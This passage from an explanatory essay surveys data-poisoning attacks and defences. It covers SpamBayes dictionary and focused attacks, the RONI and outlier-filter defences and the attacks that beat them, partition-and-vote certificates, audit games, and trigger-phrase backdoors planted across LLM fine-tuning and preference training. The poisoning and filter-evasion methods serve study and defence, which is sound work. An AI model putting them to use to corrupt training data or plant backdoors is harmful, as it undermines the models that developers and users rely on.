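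The researchers' replacement, Antidote, measures variation differently. Variance depends on squared distances, so a few large bursts can dominate it. Antidote instead looks for patterns with a large median absolute deviation, the median distance from the median. A minority of bursts has little effect on this measure. Antidote also sets its alarm threshold more robustly. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reports that the two detectors performed similarly without poisoning. With 10 per cent junk traffic, the ordinary detector's trade-off between missed floods and false alarms became much worse, while Antidote's became only slightly worse. The ordinary detector was especially weak on the routes between Chicago and Los Angeles, where even normal traffic dominated its patterns. Antidote had no comparable weakness.

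### Following the best of several filters

Instead of trying to keep one filter safe through every round of retraining, a company could run several and learn which to trust. Barreno and colleagues took this idea from the theory of prediction with expert advice. The "experts" are classifiers with different strengths, perhaps one that checks words, one that checks links and one that checks senders. The players repeat these steps K times:

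1. The defender updates the rule for combining the experts' advice.
2. The attacker chooses the distribution from which the next message comes.
3. A message arrives, each expert classifies it, and the defender combines their answers into a verdict.
4. The defender learns the correct answer and pays for any mistake.

The attacker can change strategy in every round and may control all the data. The defender chooses a method for updating the rule at the start and then sticks to it. The goal is to limit regret, which is the defender's total loss minus that of the expert that did best over all the rounds. Regret is used instead of total loss because the defender couldn't keep total loss low if every expert were bad.

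One standard method starts each expert with a weight of 1. If an expert's advice leads to a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, the defender multiplies the expert's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where η determines how quickly experts lose influence. For each message, the defender picks one expert at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and follows its advice.

The limit on regret follows from tracking the total weight. With M now standing for the number of experts, the total starts at M. At the end it is at least e^(−ηL*), the weight of the best expert, whose total loss is L*. In each round, the logarithm of the total weight falls by at least η times the defender's expected loss, minus a correction of η²/8. If L is the defender's expected total loss over K rounds, then

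−ηL* ≤ ln M − ηL + Kη²/8

and therefore

L − L* ≤ (ln M)/η + Kη/8

The best choice of η makes the two terms on the right equal, and the bound becomes

regret ≤ √((K/2) ln M)

For 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043, so an expert loses about 4 per cent of its weight with each mistake. The regret is at most about 107. If the best filter makes 200 mistakes, the company can expect to make no more than about 307, even if it did not know in advance which filter was best. Over a million rounds, the bound rises to about 1,070, which is only about 0.1 per cent of the messages.

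Adding experts raises the bound slowly, because the bound depends on the logarithm of their number. Going from 10 experts to 1,000 raises it from 107 to 186. This suits a proposal by Barreno and colleagues that a defender who discovers a successful attack should design a new expert against it and add it to the set. However, the simple bound compares the defender with one expert over the whole period, so it doesn't directly cover an expert that joins late.

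The company must choose between experts at random because an attacker could exploit a predictable choice. Suppose one expert blocks everything and another accepts everything. If the company combined them predictably, an attacker could send spam whenever the combined filter was going to accept and arrange for legitimate mail whenever it was going to block. The company would be wrong in all 10,000 rounds, even though one expert would be right in at least half of them. As with the mixture of word and link filters, the attacker may know the probabilities but must not know which expert the company will follow next.

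### What if all the experts are poisoned?

A small regret means only that the company did nearly as well as its best filter. If an attacker poisons the mail that all ten filters train on, and the best filter gets 4,000 of 10,000 messages wrong, the guarantee still allows the company about 4,107 mistakes. Barreno and colleagues separate the problem of keeping the experts' own losses low from that of keeping regret low, and the method of combining experts addresses only regret.

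The company could include an expert that the attacker can't poison, such as a filter trained on carefully checked mail and never retrained. Even if the attacker poisoned the other nine, the company would then make at most about 107 more mistakes than that filter would make. However, the fixed filter becomes less accurate as ordinary mail changes, and spammers have unlimited time to find disguises that fool it. The guarantee therefore weakens under the same conditions that made the company want to retrain.

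### An attacker who reacts to the defender

Even with sound experts, regret can be a misleading measure. It compares the company's choices with what another filter would have done on the same messages. But if the company had used another filter all along, the spammers might have sent different messages.

Suppose a company chooses each morning between a lenient and a strict filter. Spammers arrive in large numbers if the filter was lenient the day before, and stay away if it was strict. With invented numbers, the company's daily loss is:

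| | After a lenient day | After a strict day |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient filter today | 5 | 1 |
| Strict filter today | 6 | 2 |

The lenient filter is better by 1 on any given day, whatever happened the day before. A company that minimises regret will therefore learn to use it every day and lose 5 a day. Its regret is essentially zero, because switching to the strict filter on any one of those days would have meant losing 6 that day instead of 5. But a company that used the strict filter every day would lose only 2 a day, or about 30,000 less over 10,000 days.

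Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure that counts this difference. Let x₁, …, x_t be the company's choices up to day t and f_t the loss they lead to on that day. Ordinary regret against a fixed choice y is

Σ f_t(x₁, …, x_t) − Σ f_t(x₁, …, x_(t−1), y)

where the attacker still reacts to what the company actually did before. Policy regret is

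Σ f_t(x₁, …, x_t) − Σ f_t(y, …, y)

where the attacker reacts to a company that has chosen y from the beginning. If the attacker doesn't react at all, the two are the same. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) agrees that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adversary who adapts. In the example the two measures even pull in opposite directions, since always using the strict filter gives the lowest policy regret of any fixed choice but an ordinary regret of 1 a day.

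Arora and colleagues also show how a learner could achieve low regret by making the alternatives look bad instead of learning to choose well. If one choice always provokes a response that makes every option equally bad, repeating that choice keeps regret low because the alternatives look no better.

No method can guarantee low policy regret against every attacker. Arora and colleagues prove this with an attacker who picks one option that the learner has some chance of choosing in the first round. If the learner chooses it, every option has a loss of 1 in all later rounds, and otherwise every option has a loss of 0. A company that starts by picking one of ten filters at random has a 10 per cent chance of choosing the one the attacker picked, so its expected loss over 10,000 rounds is about 1,000. Its ordinary regret is zero because all the filters do equally well in each round, but its expected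 policy regret is about 1,000 because using any of the other nine filters throughout would have given a loss of zero.

Arora and colleagues give a more plausible example using EXP3, a common learning method for when the learner sees only the loss of the option it chose. An attacker who knows the method can copy its calculations and give each filter a loss equal to the probability that the learner will choose it. Whenever the learner starts to favour one filter, that filter gets the highest loss. The learner ends up choosing evenly among all the filters, and with ten filters its average loss is about 0.1 per round. If it had stuck to any single filter, its loss per round would have shrunk towards zero.

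The learner can do better if the attacker has a limited memory and reacts only to the learner's last m choices. The learner can then divide time into blocks, use one option throughout each block, and judge that option by its average loss over the block. In the two-filter example, a 100-day block with the strict filter that follows a block with the lenient one has a loss of 6 on the first day and 2 on each of the others, an average of 2.04. A lenient block that follows a strict one averages 4.96. The strict filter now has the lower average loss because each block lasts long enough for the spammers to react.

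If a method has ordinary regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, Arora and colleagues prove that using it with blocks of length b, where b is greater than m, keeps policy regret over K rounds below

b · R(K/b) + Km/b + b

The first term is the regret from choosing between options only once per block. The second allows for up to m rounds at the start of each block when the attacker is still reacting to the previous block. The last covers an incomplete block at the end. For EXP3 with a suitable block length, policy regret grows in proportion to K^(2/3), so the average regret per round still approaches zero.

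The bound per round approaches zero slowly, however. For ten filters, 10,000 rounds and an attacker who remembers only one round, the best block length is 6 and the formula gives a total bound of about 4,800, compared with 107 for ordinary regret. Over a million rounds, the bound is still about 10 per cent of the maximum loss. The bound is larger than in the ordinary game partly because the company can learn how spammers react to a filter only by using that filter, whereas in the ordinary game it can check how all ten filters would have classified each message.

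If the company retrains its filters on all the mail it has ever received, mail that a spammer sent in response to the company's choice in January can still cause mistakes in December, long after the spammer has stopped sending it. Discarding old mail limits this effect, but it also lets an attacker shift a moving mean with far fewer points. The slow attack on the Abilene detector showed that an attacker's influence can remain even after the data is discarded, if the old model helps choose the new model's training data.

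## What can a defender do about contaminated training data?

A defender can look for poisoned data and remove it before training, or train in a way that limits how much any one example affects the model. The Berkeley group tried removal first, on SpamBayes, a widely used spam filter. These experiments also tested the causative game.

### Two attacks on SpamBayes

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) assumed an attacker with fairly little power. The attacker could write the body of a message but not its headers, and the company always correctly labelled the planted messages as spam. The attacker wanted to get legitimate mail blocked.

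SpamBayes starts by giving each word w a raw score:

P(w) = s / (s + h)

Here s is the fraction of spam training messages that contain the word, and h is the same fraction for legitimate training messages. A word scores 1 if it occurs only in spam and 0 if it occurs only in legitimate mail. The filter then moves the scores of rare words towards a preset value, because a word seen twice is weak evidence. To judge a message, it combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words into a number between 0 and 1. By default, the filter's two thresholds are 0.15 and 0.9.

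Suppose the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and the word "gasket" appears in 20 legitimate messages and no spam. Its raw score is 0. If an attacker plants 101 messages containing the word, the score rises to

(101/5,101) / (101/5,101 + 20/5,000) = 0.83

Words that the attacker leaves out become slightly more innocent, because the total number of spam messages has grown.

Adding a word to a planted message doesn't change the score of any other word, and a higher word score never makes a message look more legitimate, so extra words can only help the attacker. An attacker who knows nothing about the company's mail does best to include every word, so the group planted whole dictionaries and called this the dictionary attack. In the focused attack, the attacker wants to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and only needs to include the words likely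 to be in it.

Barreno and colleagues tested the dictionary attack again in 2010 on training sets of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam. The attacker controlled 1 per cent of the messages, or about ten. The filter then sorted legitimate mail as follows:

| Words in the planted messages | Legitimate (%) | Unsure (%) | Spam (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Spelling dictionary | 66 | 23 | 12 |
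| Usenet word list | 47 | 29 | 24 |
| Every possible word (simulated) | 4.6 | 12 | 83 |

The figure of 1 per cent understates the size of the attack. In the 2008 experiments, when the planted messages made up 2 per cent of the mail, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the other messages together. Nelson and colleagues point this out, and add that people are more likely to notice the number of messages than the number of words. A company that checked message length could easily spot this version of the attack.

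The focused attack needs far fewer words. An attacker who planted 300 messages in a training set of 5,000 and guessed only 30 per cent of the target's words changed how the filter classified 60 per cent of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox about 90 per cent of the time.

### Rejecting messages that do harm

The group's main defence was Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. It ignores what a message looks like and measures what happens when the filter trains on it. The 2010 version works like this:

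1. From mail it already has, the company draws three pairs of sets, each with 100 messages for training and 100 for a quiz.
2. For each pair, it trains one filter on the training messages alone and another on the same messages plus the candidate.
3. It compares how many quiz messages the two filters classify correctly, and averages the difference over the three pairs.
4. It repeats the test with 50 ordinary messages to see how much a harmless addition changes the results.
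5. It rejects the candidate if the loss of accuracy, on either spam or legitimate mail, is more than three standard deviations worse than the median for the ordinary messages.

The small training sets make the test sensitive, because one candidate among 100 messages makes up about the same share of the training data as the whole dictionary attack did of the full set.

RONI rejected every dictionary message, whichever word list the attacker used, and the filter again classified 95 per cent of legitimate mail correctly. RONI also wrongly rejected 2.8 per cent of ordinary legitimate messages and 3.1 per cent of ordinary spam. Without an attack, these rejections lowered the share of legitimate mail classified correctly from 97 to 95 per cent. But they raised the share of spam caught from 80 to 87 per cent, evidently because training on some ordinary messages makes the filter less accurate.

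With RONI, training took about a hundred times as long, because the company has to train several filters for each message it considers. Barreno and colleagues also worry that RONI might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam if these look more like legitimate mail than older spam.

RONI mostly failed against the focused attack. It removed 7 per cent of the planted messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25 per cent when the attacker knew them all. In the second case, the filter still classified only 21 per cent of the targets as legitimate, compared with none before RONI was applied.

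A dictionary message raises the scores of thousands of words, so it is bound to cause errors on some of the quiz messages. A focused message causes an error on one future message, which isn't in the quiz. Any test of average accuracy has this problem, because a good targeted attack hardly changes the average. The decoys for the watch advertisement would probably pass as well. A company that knew the attacker's target could add similar messages to the quiz, such as old bids from the same suppliers, but companies usually don't know the target.

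RONI also assumes that the mail it uses to test new messages is clean. If the attacker has already poisoned that mail, the company would be judging new messages by how well they agree with the poisoned ones.

The 2008 paper describes a second defence, which keeps the poisoned data. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail together, so the ranking of messages might stay much the same even when the thresholds no longer work. The company therefore trains the filter on half its data and uses the other half to choose new thresholds. In a preliminary test, the filter never classified legitimate mail as spam. But it classified almost all spam as "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1 per cent of the messages, so users would have had to sort the spam themselves.

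### How much damage can get past a filter?

RONI stopped dictionary attacks built from three word lists, but a better dictionary attack might have succeeded. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) looked for a limit on the damage that any attack, known or unknown, could do. They used the Berkeley group's causative game, with a defender who discards outliers and trains on the remaining data. Let F be the set of points that the outlier filter accepts. The attacker adds poisoned points equal in number to a fraction ε of the clean data, and only those in F can affect training.

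The argument has four steps:

1. With enough data, the loss on new inputs is close to the average loss on the clean training data.
2. Losses are never negative, so the loss on the clean data is at most the loss on the clean and poisoned data together.
3. The defender picks the weights w that minimise this combined loss, after the attacker has picked the poison that makes the minimum as high as possible.
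4. If the attacker could pick the poison after seeing w, the result could only be worse for the defender. Calculating that case therefore gives an upper limit.

The limit is

min over w of [ average clean loss + ε × highest loss at any point in F ]

The second term is simple because an attacker who has seen the weights w would put all the poison at the single worst point. A program can solve the problem by simulating a repeated game. In each round, it finds the worst point in F for the current weights, then adjusts the weights to do better on that point. The points it finds form an actual attack. If the learner in the simulation has low average regret, the training loss under this attack is close to the limit, so the designer learns both the limit and an attack that nearly reaches it.

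The limit is approximate. It relies on the first step and on the filter keeping the clean data that matters. It also requires access to clean data and a convex loss, which rules out neural networks. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore offer it as a way to compare defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a system in use.

The first experiments gave the defender an unrealistic advantage, a filter that knows the true centre of each class and removes points too far from it. On two image tasks, telling the digit 1 from 7 and dogs from fish, no attack tried pushed the error above 4 per cent, even with poison equal to 30 per cent of the clean data. The calculated limits on the error were 7 and 10 per cent respectively. On reviews from the film site IMDB, 3 per cent poison raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent. The reviews contain nearly 90,000 different words, most of which say little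 about whether the reviewer liked the film, so an attacker can build many strange reviews that are no further from the centre than ordinary ones.

A real company has to estimate the centres from data that may include the poison. In the threshold filter example, the 90 genuine harmful messages score between 8 and 12, with a mean of 10. If the company discards everything more than 2 from the true mean, the attacker can plant messages no higher than 12. If it instead uses the mean of all the messages it received, ten planted messages raise that mean slightly, and the attacker can place them at 12.2. Ninety planted messages at 14 raise the mean to 12, so the company keeps all of them and discards half of the genuine messages for being too low.

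The same thing happened with the images. Once the filter had to estimate the centres, 30 per cent poison raised the error on the digits from 1 to 40 per cent. With 5 per cent or less, the digits were still safe.

### Poison that looks normal

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked five common kinds of outlier filter. These discard points that are far from the centre of their class, far from that centre in the direction that separates the classes, far from their nearest neighbours, badly fitted by a model trained on all the data, or outside the main patterns of variation in the data. Their attacks got past these filters, while none of the older attacks they tested did. With 3 per cent poison, the error of a spam classifier trained on Enron emails rose from 3 to 24 per cent, and the error on IMDB reviews rose from 12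 to 29 per cent.

The attacks put the planted points close together. A filter that measures the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour does not flag six nearly identical messages, however different they are from everyone else's. The attacks also include the filters in the attacker's optimisation problem, so that it only considers points the filters would accept. To make this fast enough, one attack first looks for weights that fit the training data well but would do badly on new data, and then for poison that would lead the learner to those weights.

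Because the learner fits the poisoned points, the defender can't identify them by high loss either. Koh and colleagues also found that stronger regularisation, which the Berkeley group had suggested in 2006 as a defence against every class of causative attack, can make the attack more damaging. Regularisation stops the learner from fitting the few poisoned points as special cases, so they continue to affect the whole model.

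These attackers know the clean data, the training method and even the test data. An attacker who knew less would presumably do less damage. But the older filters had looked good mainly because they were tested against attacks that were not designed to evade them.

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) tests whether a defender gains by switching to a different method of ranking suspicious examples when the attacker has adapted to the first. Switching brought no clear benefit, although removing 5 per cent of the data by either method cut the attack's success rate by 4 to 5 percentage points.

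*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several filters on a language model fine-tuning dataset of 5,040 harmless examples and 100 poisoned ones. The filters included three anomaly detectors for text and a language model that judged the quality of each example. The filter with the highest F-measure, 0.378, missed most of the poisoned examples.

A defender can rewrite the training data without first finding the poison. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) uses another language model to rewrite all the fine-tuning data before training. This should work best when a backdoor depends on exact wording. It is less clear that rewriting would remove poison in the content, such as a false claim that the rewriter simply rephrases.

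### Dividing the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposes a defence that doesn't require the defender to recognise poisoned examples. The defender splits the training data into k separate parts, trains a small model on each, and has the models vote on every input. Each planted example lands in only one part, so it can change only one model's vote.

Suppose 550 models classify a message as legitimate and 450 classify it as spam, a lead of 100 votes. Each planted example can turn at most one vote for "legitimate" into a vote for "spam", which shortens the lead by two. With 49 planted examples, the lead is still at least 2. With 50, there can be a tie, which a fixed rule then breaks. In general, a verdict withstands about half as many planted examples as its lead in votes.

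The proof assumes that one planted example gives the attacker complete control of any model trained on it. It also requires that the part an example is assigned to depend only on the example itself. If the defender dealt the examples out in order, one insertion at the front could shift all the others into different parts and change every model. Levine and Feizi therefore assign each image by the sum of its pixel values. The proof allows for an attacker who knows this rule and spreads the poison over as many parts as possible. Training must also be repeatable, so that a model changes only if its data does.

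This guarantee, called a certificate, applies to a single input. Steinhardt and colleagues' limit applies to average loss, which an attack on one message would barely change. A certificate for a competitor's bid holds even if the attacker uses the whole budget to target that bid.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection extends to backdoors if the trigger has no effect without poisoned training data. The models vote on the input containing the trigger, and the poison still reaches at most one model per planted example.

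The price is accuracy, because each model sees so little data. The third column below gives the number of insertions or deletions that the defence provably withstands on at least half of the test images, counting only images it classifies correctly:

| Data | Models | Changes withstood | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Accuracy of one model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9 | 77.0 |
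| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4 | 49.5 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 50 | 9 | 70.2 | 56.4 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 250 | 5 | 55.7 | 35.2 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2 | 73.9 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9 | 35.6 |

Voting works well on the digits. Each of the 3,000 models is trained on about 20 images and is right only half the time, but together they are right 93 per cent of the time. The defence is hard to recommend on CIFAR-10, where nine changes are only 0.018 per cent of the training set and an ordinary ResNet-18, though a different network, reaches 95 per cent accuracy on clean data. Using more models doesn't help there, because they become so weak that their votes spread across the classes and the winning class leads by less.

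A defender can guarantee much more if there is good reason to trust the inputs and assume that the attacker can alter only labels. Each model can then learn general features from all the images, which the attacker hasn't touched, and needs only the labels from its own part of the data. With this approach, 1,000 models on CIFAR-10 withstand 392 changed labels with an accuracy of 89 per cent.

The certificates would have been too small for the SpamBayes attacks. A training set of 5,000 messages divides into 50 parts of 100, and even 50 unanimous votes can withstand at most 25 planted messages, while the focused attacks used 100 to 300.

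Dividing the training data among several models and having them vote may be close to the best anyone can do. If a task takes n clean examples to learn, a defender with N examples can train about N/n competent models, so the vote withstands at most about N/2n planted examples. Under the lethal dose conjecture, no learner can tolerate more than some constant multiple of N/n planted examples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) concludes that, if the conjecture is true, dividing and voting is optimal up to a constant factor, as long as the models learn as efficiently as possible. Better defences would then have to come mostly from learners that need fewer examples.

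### Guarantees for language models

A classifier gives one answer, but a language model writes a sequence of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before. If poison changes the third token, a certificate for the fourth no longer applies, because the models would be voting on how to continue a different text. A guarantee that nothing changes may also be more than the user needs. Starting an answer with "To" instead of "You" does no harm, so it may be enough to guarantee that poison can't make the model give dangerous advice, such as mixing bleach with ammonia.

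*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) defines two properties. An output is stable if a given number of changes to the training data can't alter it, and valid if they can't turn it into a particular harmful output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 models vote on an AI agent's next action, and 300 vote to pay the right client, 150 to ask for confirmation and 50 to pay a thief. An attacker who changes 76 votes can make "ask for confirmation" win, 226 to 224. For a bank, the relevant number is the 126 votes the attacker has to change to make "pay a thief" win, 176 to 174.

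For longer outputs, the models vote on one token at a time, and the certificate for the whole text is the smallest of the certificates for its tokens. All the models must finish voting on a token before any can start on the next. Voting on whole phrases is faster, but the votes are then split among many slightly different phrasings, which shrinks the winning phrase's lead.

In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of agents using software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a language model with a billion parameters on each. In the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the data, to make the agent choose another valid tool call. The maximum with 500 models is 250, so the models were nearly unanimous. The models' vote picked the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model before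 fine-tuning. On a single graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, though a company could avoid the delay by running all the models in parallel. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times as fast, but accuracy fell to 54 per cent, and the minimum number of examples an attacker would have to change fell to 163 in the median case.

Results were much weaker for preference data, in which people's choices between two answers teach a model how to behave. These tests used only 20 models, so no certificate could cover more than about ten changes. With a plain vote, an average of about six tokens at the start of an answer were certain to stay the same if one example changed, and half a token or less if nine did. The guarantees for validity were stronger. One change couldn't force the models to continue a chosen unsafe answer for the first 20 to 25 tokens,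 and nine changes couldn't do so for the first eight or nine.

The vote also helped against an attack well beyond what the certificates cover. Ghitu and Wicker ran a known attack that manipulates 10 per cent of the preference data, enough to reach all 20 models. In the most successful case, it worked 49 per cent of the time against a single model and 6 per cent of the time against the vote. However, the attack was designed for a single model, and the experience with outlier filters suggests reserving judgement until the vote has been tested against an attack designed to beat it.

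All these guarantees cover fine-tuning only. The 500 models start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted during pretraining would be in all of them and could control every vote. Dividing the pretraining data as well would make each model much smaller. To withstand the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted, the vote would need a lead of about 500, and so at least 500 models. Each could train on no more than a five-hundredth of a corpus of 260 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, whereas the whole corpus is enough for one with 13 billion.

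Researchers are also working on certificates that don't use voting. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) offers a framework for certifying training against poisoning and for related problems such as making a model forget data. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) builds on differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence the result of training. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a survey of web security, still lists preventing poisoning as an open challenge for the large pipelines behind today's language models. Its recommendations include keeping verifiable records of where data came from.

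### Where to spend a limited audit

People can catch poisoned data that automatic filters miss, but they can't read everything. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating the choice of what to check as a Stackelberg security game, the kind of model that airports use to schedule patrols. The proposal covers poisoned training data, with a focus on preference data from crowd workers. The defender commits to an auditing policy, and the attacker learns something about it before deciding which data to corrupt.

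An older model, *Audit Games* (2013), applies the same idea to a hospital that checks whether employees have viewed patient records without good reason. It argues that an audit policy should work even when it is public, which is Kerckhoffs's principle.

Suppose a company has time to audit only one of two batches of preference data, and an audit always finds any poison. Undetected poison would do 10 units of damage in the first batch and 5 in the second. If the company always audits the first batch, the attacker poisons the second and does 5 units of damage. If the company audits the first batch with probability ⅔ and the second with probability ⅓, the expected damage is ⅓ × 10 ≈ 3.3 from poisoning the first batch and ⅔ × 5 ≈ 3.3 from poisoning the second. Even an attacker who knows these probabilities can't expect to do more damage than that. The company gains by being unpredictable, as with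 Ou and Samavi's random filters.

This assumes that an audit always finds the poison. If an audit finds it only a quarter of the time, as RONI did against the best-informed focused attack, the first batch is the better target for the attacker even when the company always audits it. The company's best policy is then to audit that batch every time rather than randomise, and the expected damage is 7.5. Improving detection would reduce the damage more than improving the audit schedule. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives optimal audit policies for other settings but leaves noisy or partial verification as an open problem.

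Poisoning also differs from an attack on an airport terminal because the damage comes from many examples acting together. Standard security games assume that the attacker strikes one target and that the payoff depends only on that target and whether it was guarded. Say an attacker plants 250 poisoned examples in a large data set, and reviewers who always recognise poison check a random 1 per cent of it. On average they remove two or three of the 250, which hardly weakens the attack. But they have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one. If all 250 came from the same crowd worker, one find is enough reason for the defender to discard everything that worker submitted. Auditing would then work mainly by exposing the source, and an attacker could make it less effective by spreading the examples across many accounts.

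Kim and colleagues report no experiments on poisoning, and they acknowledge that the payoffs will be hard to estimate, since the company would need to know how much harm each possible corruption would cause, despite noisy data and annotators who may be working together. They suggest aiming audits at the examples with the most influence on the model and at annotators who behave oddly. They also want audits to stay random, because an attacker who works out a fixed rule can put poisoned data where it won't be audited.

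## Does the division still hold for language models?

Barreno and colleagues defined their games for a program that learns from one training set and then classifies. A language model trains in several stages, on data from different suppliers. After training, it may read web pages, company documents and notes saved from earlier conversations. An attacker might be able to write to any of these, so "access to the training data" can mean several things.

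### Poison at successive stages

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers and then train it on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with the better one marked. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) directly adjusts the model to favour the better answer in each pair. Alternatively, developers train a separate reward model to score answers. The language model then writes new answers, and PPO adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely.

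In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned these stages separately and together, using Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their backdoor was meant to make a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present. The fine-tuning set had 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. To poison a fine-tuning example, they added the trigger after the harmful request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. To poison a preference pair, they added the trigger to the request and swapped the better and worse answers.

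Poisoning 90 examples, which made up 2 per cent of the refusals and less than 0.4 per cent of the fine-tuning set, made the model comply with more than 90 per cent of triggered requests straight after fine-tuning. Preference training on clean data, with DPO or PPO, then brought the attack's success rate close to zero at every model size. Anyone who tested only the finished model would conclude that the backdoor was gone.

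But the earlier poison still made a difference if the preference data contained poison too. For the smallest Qwen model, trained with DPO, the results were:

| Refusals poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Triggered requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | none | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| none | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a budget of 1.5 per cent between the stages works better than using it all in one. The gain over poisoning only the preference data is 18 requests out of 250. The budgets are also hard to compare, because 0.5 per cent of the refusals is only about 22 examples, and the other percentages refer to a different data set.

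With PPO, poisoning 5 per cent of the preference pairs had almost no effect after clean fine-tuning, and poisoned fine-tuning had almost no effect after clean PPO, but combining the two attacks largely succeeded. This is probably because PPO can only strengthen answers the model already gives sometimes. If the model always refuses, there are no harmful answers for a poisoned reward model to reinforce, but poisoned fine-tuning teaches the model to give some. DPO doesn't have this limitation, because the preference pairs themselves contain the harmful answers.

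Model size may matter as well. The paper describes the smallest Qwen model as entirely resistant to the PPO combination, even with 10 per cent of the pairs poisoned. But one of its chart captions attributes a successful combination to the same model, so I wouldn't rely on this point.

A clean stage between two poisoned ones can also keep them from combining. Clean DPO after poisoned fine-tuning largely suppressed the backdoor, and poisoning the reward model afterwards did not restore it. However, a backdoor planted during DPO did persist into PPO.

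In the notation of the causative game, the final model is

f = H₃(X₃, H₂(X₂, H₁(X₁)))

with one data set and one procedure for each stage. Anyone who can write to X₁, X₂ or X₃ is a causative attacker. That is correct, but it puts an attack that fails completely in the same class as one that works every time.

### Several attackers

One attacker who poisons several stages still fits the Berkeley game, because A_T can specify what goes into each data set. But data from different suppliers may be poisoned by different attackers, and Sanderson and colleagues also consider attackers who know nothing about each other's data, budgets or aims.

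Suppose a hotel chain wants an assistant to recommend its hotels, and a thief wants it to reveal passwords. The thief's success costs the company a lot and brings the hotel chain nothing, so the company's loss no longer equals either attacker's gain. One attacker's best move may also depend on the other's. With invented numbers, say that poisoning costs each attacker 1, and brings each of them 4 if both do it and nothing otherwise. Each cell gives the hotel chain's payoff, then the thief's:

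| | Thief poisons | Thief doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel chain poisons | 3, 3 | −1, 0 |
| Hotel chain doesn't | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

This game has two equilibria without randomisation, one where both attackers poison and one where neither does. Each attacker does best to poison if they think the other is more than 25 per cent likely to do so. The outcome for the company therefore depends on what the attackers believe about each other, which a model with a single attacker cannot represent. If the company tests each attack separately, it will find both harmless.

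Treating the company as a third player and making the payoffs sum to zero doesn't help, because the minimax theorem covers only two-player games. Any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who loses whatever the other two gain in total, so being zero-sum guarantees very little in a three-player game. In the experiments, the company isn't even a strategic player, because it follows a fixed training procedure.

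The company can still find an upper limit on its loss by imagining a single attacker who has everyone's access and only wants to do damage. For a given training procedure, no group of attackers can do more harm than this one could. The limit may be much too high, though, because attackers can also get in each other's way, as when two hotel chains each try to become the assistant's first recommendation.

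Attackers with different triggers didn't help each other much in practice. In one test on Llama, one attacker poisoned 1 per cent of the refusals in the fine-tuning data and another poisoned 1 per cent of the DPO pairs. A clean reward model scored the answers to harmful requests, with lower scores for more harmful answers. The average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the fine-tuning attacker's trigger and −5.23 with the DPO attacker's. With PPO instead of DPO, the fine-tuning attacker's trigger had no measurable effect and the other attacker's trigger had almost none.

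The strong combinations all came from experiments that used the same trigger at both stages. Sanderson and colleagues use the term "single-attacker illusion" to mean that attackers who look harmless alone can be dangerous together, but their evidence mostly concerns one attacker with access to two stages. To combine as strongly, separate attackers would have to choose the same trigger by chance or copy it from the same source.

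### Where does the hypothesis end?

All the poison so far ends up in the model's weights. Many assistants also consult a store of text when they answer:

answer = g(w, S, x)

When a language model answers a question using text retrieved from a store, the type of attack depends on what counts as the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is the weights alone, the retrieved text is part of the input, so someone who writes to the store is shaping the evaluation data and the attack is exploratory. If the hypothesis includes both the weights and the store, the same person is changing the hypothesis and the attack is causative.

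A database can be part of what a model has learned. The nearest-neighbour classifier, one of the oldest learning methods, has no weights. It stores its training examples and gives each new message the label of the most similar ones. Adding a false example to that store is poisoning, so an attack isn't exploratory just because it changes stored data rather than weights.

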